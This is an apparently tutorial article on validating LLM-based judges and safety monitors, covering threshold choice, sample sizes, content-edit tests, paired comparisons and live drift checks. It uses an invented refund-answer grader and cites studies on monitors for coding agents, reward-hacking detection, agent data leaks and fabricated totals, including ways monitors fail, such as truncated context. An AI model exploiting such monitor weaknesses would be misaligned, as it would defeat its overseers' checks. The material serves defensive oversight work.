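A constant judge also does more damage in a chain, where a flawed model it approves becomes the next overseer, than in a set of parallel checks. If three checks in a chain each independently catch a flawed model 90% of the time, the chance that all three would do so is 73%, but it drops to zero if one of them always approves. When several monitors check the same action, a constant one adds nothing, but the others still work.

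## How should a judge be tested before and during use?

Testing a judge requires a few hundred labelled items and criteria for passing, set before the judge gives its first verdict. In an invented example, a shop's AI assistant answers questions about refunds, and about 5% of its answers are wrong. A grader reads the question, the refund policy and the answer, gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and flags the answer if the score reaches a threshold. Staff check the flagged answers before they go out.

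### Fix the configuration and choose the threshold

Usami and colleagues consider a judge new if its model version, chat template, marking guide, sampling settings, parser or serving software changes, so they record all six before they start.

The threshold should depend on costs. Let M be the harm done by a missed bad answer and F the harm done by a false alarm. If the score were a reliable probability p that the answer is bad, flagging would be worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

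p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the grader should flag anything with more than a 9% chance of being bad. A threshold of 50% is right only if both errors do equal harm.

Most judges' scores are not reliable probabilities, so the team tries several thresholds on labelled development answers. The last three columns show expected harm per 1,000 answers, counting one false alarm as 1.

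| Flag at a score of | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | J | Harm if M = 3 | Harm if M = 10 | Harm if M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | **109** | 319 | 919 |
| 6 or more | 62% | 9% | 0.53 | 143 | **276** | 656 |
| 4 or more | 80% | 25% | 0.55 | 268 | 338 | **538** |
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | 0 | 150 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Always flag | 100% | 100% | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

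The team decides that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and chooses a threshold of 6, although 4 gives a slightly higher J. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra point of false alarms adds at least (1 − π)F / (πM) points to the catch rate, where π is the base rate and F and M are the harms of a false alarm and a miss. Here that minimum is 1.9 points. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 adds 3.1 points per point of false alarms, but lowering it from 6 to 4 adds only 1.1.

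A conventional false-alarm target can be far too high for a monitor's alarms to be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) studies alarms that interrupt robots. On one benchmark, a monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have done more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold for a nominal rate of 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

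### How many items are enough?

Some checks look for an event that should never happen, such as passing an answer to the wrong question. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Usami and colleagues used this formula to get an upper limit of 2.9% from 0 false preferences in 102 pairs. The formula also gives the number of error-free trials needed to support a given limit. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a 5% limit needs at least 59 independent good items and a 1% limit needs 299.

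The trials have to be independent. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of an event that never occurred in 20 attempts, with the caveat that the attempts came from only four tasks. If all attempts at the same task had the same outcome, there would be only four independent trials, and the limit would be 53%.

For J, the standard error is

√[catch × (1 − catch) / bad items + false alarm × (1 − false alarm) / good items].

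A test has an 80% chance of telling a given J from zero at the usual 5% significance level when J is about 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies this to a J of 0.2.

| Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Bad items, with equally many good ones | Bad items, with unlimited good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 48 |
| 25% and 5% | 47 | 37 |

About 100 items of each kind are therefore enough to detect a J of 0.2. Detecting a J of 0.1 takes about 390 of each. The shop's team also wants a fairly precise estimate, so it uses 200 of each, taken from about 4,000 past answers staff had already checked.

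### Build the test and set the pass marks

Some of the good items in a test should look bad. In a test for coding agents, Beno included harmless actions such as a dry run of a deletion, and a note that only quoted a delete command. Beno also kept all cases from one scenario together when dividing the data, so that near-copies of development items could not appear in the final test. Chen and colleagues recommend recording how each label arose and how well a rule based only on surface features, such as length, predicts it.

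The team then makes 100 content edits and 100 neutral ones. Half of the content edits change an amount or a deadline, and half remove a condition, such as the requirement that the item be unused. People should check every edit. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite 16 agent transcripts to break the marking criteria, and a human reviewer had to change 14 of them.

The null inputs are one blank answer and 60 correct answers attached to unrelated questions. A grader that compares two answers must also be tested with their order swapped. This grader judges one answer at a time, so the team instead reruns the 400 labelled items with the two possible verdicts listed in the opposite order. The team counts unreadable replies as errors.

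| Check | Pass mark | Result | 95% interval | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies | At most 1% | 5 of 1,261 (0.4%) | 0.2% to 0.9% | Yes |
| Blank answer | Flagged | Flagged | n/a | Yes |
| Wrong-question answers passed | Upper limit at most 5% | 0 of 60 | Up to 4.9% | Yes |
| Verdicts changed by the swap | Upper limit at most 10% | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 2.1% to 5.8% | Yes |
| Catch rate | Lower limit at least 50% | 124 of 200 (62%) | 55% to 68% | Yes |
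| False-alarm rate | Upper limit at most 15% | 18 of 200 (9%) | 6% to 14% | Yes |
| J | Lower limit at least 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | Yes |
| S | Lower limit at least 0.85 | 94 of 100 (0.94) | 0.88 to 0.97 | Yes |
| R, amounts and deadlines | Lower limit at least 0.40 | 46 of 50 (0.92) | 0.81 to 0.97 | Yes |
| R, removed conditions | Lower limit at least 0.40 | 12 of 50 (0.24) | 0.14 to 0.37 | **No** |

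The grader detects wrong numbers but rarely a missing condition, and the overall R of 0.58 hides this because it looks acceptable. The team doesn't deploy the grader. They add the policy's conditions to its instructions, with examples of answers that do and don't state them properly, and run the test again.

Usami and colleagues also use a third outcome besides pass and fail. If more than 1% of replies are unreadable, they put the judge on hold and draw no conclusion about its verdicts.

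### Analyse pairs as pairs

The revised grader catches 138 of the 200 bad answers, up from 124 for the earlier version on the same answers. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the 7-point gain would run from −2 to +16 points, and the team couldn't rule out chance.

But most of that uncertainty comes from how hard the items happen to be, and both versions faced the same items. Only the answers on which the two versions disagree carry information about the difference. The revised grader caught 20 that the original missed and missed 6 that the original caught. With n items, the gain and its standard error are

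gain = (newly caught − newly missed) / n

standard error = √[newly caught + newly missed − (newly caught − newly missed)² / n] / n.

The interval is now 2 to 12 points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur less than 1% of the time. False alarms fell from 18 to 17, so J rose from 0.53 to about 0.61.

If a judge gives no valid verdict on an item in one condition, that item can't be compared across conditions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares conditions only on items with a valid verdict in both. This keeps the comparison fair, but the number of items dropped should still be reported.

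A result can also look too certain if related items, such as several edits of one answer or several alarms in one session, are treated as separate pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole base sentences with all their edits, and Beno resampled whole scenarios. In *WAtcher* (2026), a study of robot safety, 178 hazardous proposals came from 105 trials, because a robot that had been stopped often proposed nearly the same movement again.

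The team wrote its revision after seeing where the grader failed, so the old items can't serve as the final test. Beno therefore wrote 16 new scenarios.

### Which repairs improve discrimination?

Refitting the cut-off on existing scores changes only the threshold. Stricter instructions often have much the same effect. In Usami and colleagues' tests, they made Qwen 2.5 32B call more ties. Jain and colleagues' minority veto also changes a threshold, by lowering the number of objections needed to reject an answer.

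Clearer rules can help a judge distinguish cases it should flag from cases it shouldn't. Adding examples to Beno's rules improved results on the new scenarios too, where the catch rate rose for 22 of the 23 models and needless interruptions fell for 21. The ten strongest models kept nearly all of the gain when the examples no longer named specific commands, so these models were not just matching words.

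Restoring missing evidence helps too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a monitor rejected a correct order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order's status, although the full record contained it. In another case of the same fault, the software had cut the monitor's view from 20 messages to 8 because the text was too long. Beno found that shortening very long actions reduced the catch rate of ten models from 100% to 65.2%, so switching between those models would not have helped. An explicit comparison rule improved Xu's monitors only when combined with a real second run. Swapping the order of two answers and averaging the scores removes the effect of position.

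Using a larger model or adding another one is less certain to help. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a more capable monitor was better at separating cheating from honest failure. But among the smaller monitors, one with 3 billion parameters flagged almost nothing, and one with 8 billion often flagged ordinary work. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that an extra monitor adds discriminating power only if it can distinguish two cases that the existing monitors together cannot.

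### Checks in live use

Suppose a test on fresh items confirms the revised grader's catch rate of 69% and false-alarm rate of 8.5%. In use, the team can see only how often it flags:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + base rate × J.

With 5% of answers wrong, the grader should flag 8.5% + 5% × 0.605, or about 11.5%, of all answers. A sudden change in this rate is worth investigating, since it may come from a broken parser or a new kind of question. But a steady rate is only weak evidence that the grader still works. If the grader began flagging 11.5% of answers at random, the flag rate would stay the same while the catch rate fell to 11.5%. And if the share of wrong answers doubled to 10%, the flag rate would rise by only three points.

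Checking every day produces false alarms. With 1,000 answers a day, the flag rate will fall between about 9.5% and 13.5% on 95% of days by chance alone, so a month of daily checks has a 79% chance of at least one reading outside that range. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) simulates many series with no change and chooses a cut-off that limits false alarms over the whole monitoring period. Its simulations used a run-in of 30 days, and a longer run-in made little difference to the cut-off.

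Inserting items with known answers directly tests whether the grader can tell good answers from bad ones. If the shop adds five bad answers a day to the grader's normal work, it has 100 after 20 working days. It should expect the grader to catch between 60 and 78 of them, and a lower count is a reason to investigate. The shop also needs to insert known good answers to measure false alarms. The inserted items must resemble current traffic, and the software has to remove them before they reach a customer.

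A team should repeat the full test after any change of model, prompt, parser or settings, because even small changes can affect the results. When Beno gave a general instruction once per request instead of repeating it in every question, the catch rate rose for 11 models and fell for 12, with changes from −11.1 to +6.7 points, though part of this may reflect the different dates of the runs. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model caused more disagreement between judges than the prompt or the rating scale did. Providers also update hosted models without notice, so a scheduled rerun on fixed items is useful even when the team has changed nothing.

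### When bad cases are rare

At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 100 bad items by random sampling would mean labelling about 100,000. Checking a sample of the items the monitor accepted takes less labelling but gives an imprecise estimate of the share of bad items it catches. In *WAtcher*, the monitor rejected 146 of 178 hazardous proposals and 520 of 9,758 safe ones, so it accepted 9,270. In a separate replay, people checked 400 accepted proposals and found 2 hazardous ones. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. Applying that interval to the 9,270 accepted proposals would put the monitor's catch rate between 47% and 96%.

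A team in this position can plant bad cases or edit good ones to make them bad, and report the result as a catch rate on planted cases. It can still measure false alarms on real traffic, where good items are plentiful. Sometimes there are too few cases to support any conclusion. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) set a minimum of ten fabrications in advance, found only nine in 175 runs, and made no claim about detecting them. Instead, it used a conventional program to recalculate each stated total from the results the agent had received.

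### Thresholds set to control risk

Some monitors come with a statistical limit on false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a second model to score a text as it is being written, and raise an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. They choose the highest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of safe texts in a calibration set. With 100 safe texts and a target of 5%, the rule allows four false alarms. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may still give a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target with a stated confidence. By Gao's exact formula, 95% confidence allows only one false alarm among the 100.

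Both versions kept false alarms within the target in Schirmer and colleagues' tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations. The catch rate was close to 100% with a scoring model trained for the task and below 80% with a general guard model. The monitors flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complex methods did.

A monitor that never flags anything raises no false alarms, so a limit on false alarms does not guard against a fixed verdict. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read an agent's activations had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases.

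The guarantee also assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration data. In the same test, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. The calibration data must also be separate. *CURA* (2026) distinguishes a certified threshold, chosen on calibration runs, from one tuned to match a target on the recorded runs, which it treats as only descriptive.

Finally, the limit has to apply to whatever an alarm interrupts, so if an alarm stops the agent, the threshold has to be set per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studied detectors for data leaks by agents and found that with a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag.

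### Published protocols and reporting cards

*Reliability without Validity* proposes a *Minimum Viable Validation Protocol* with five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Judge each pair in both orders, and report how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
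4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two highly repeatable judges with strong position bias, fail the last step. The protocol sets no minimum kappa, so it would not by itself reject a constant judge. It also doesn't include content edits, so a grader like the shop's, which overlooked missing conditions but did well otherwise, could pass every step.

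*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers five cards for reporting the choices behind a judge. Their 45 questions cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Some would have helped in the shop's audit, such as whether the test set includes hard cases, why the team stopped adjusting the prompt, and which model version it used on which date. Others concern whether the quality should be measured at all and who a wrong result could harm. The cards cover whether a team has tested its judge for validity and reliability, but they set no pass marks, so a completed card for a grader or monitor should also give the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of items used to calculate each.
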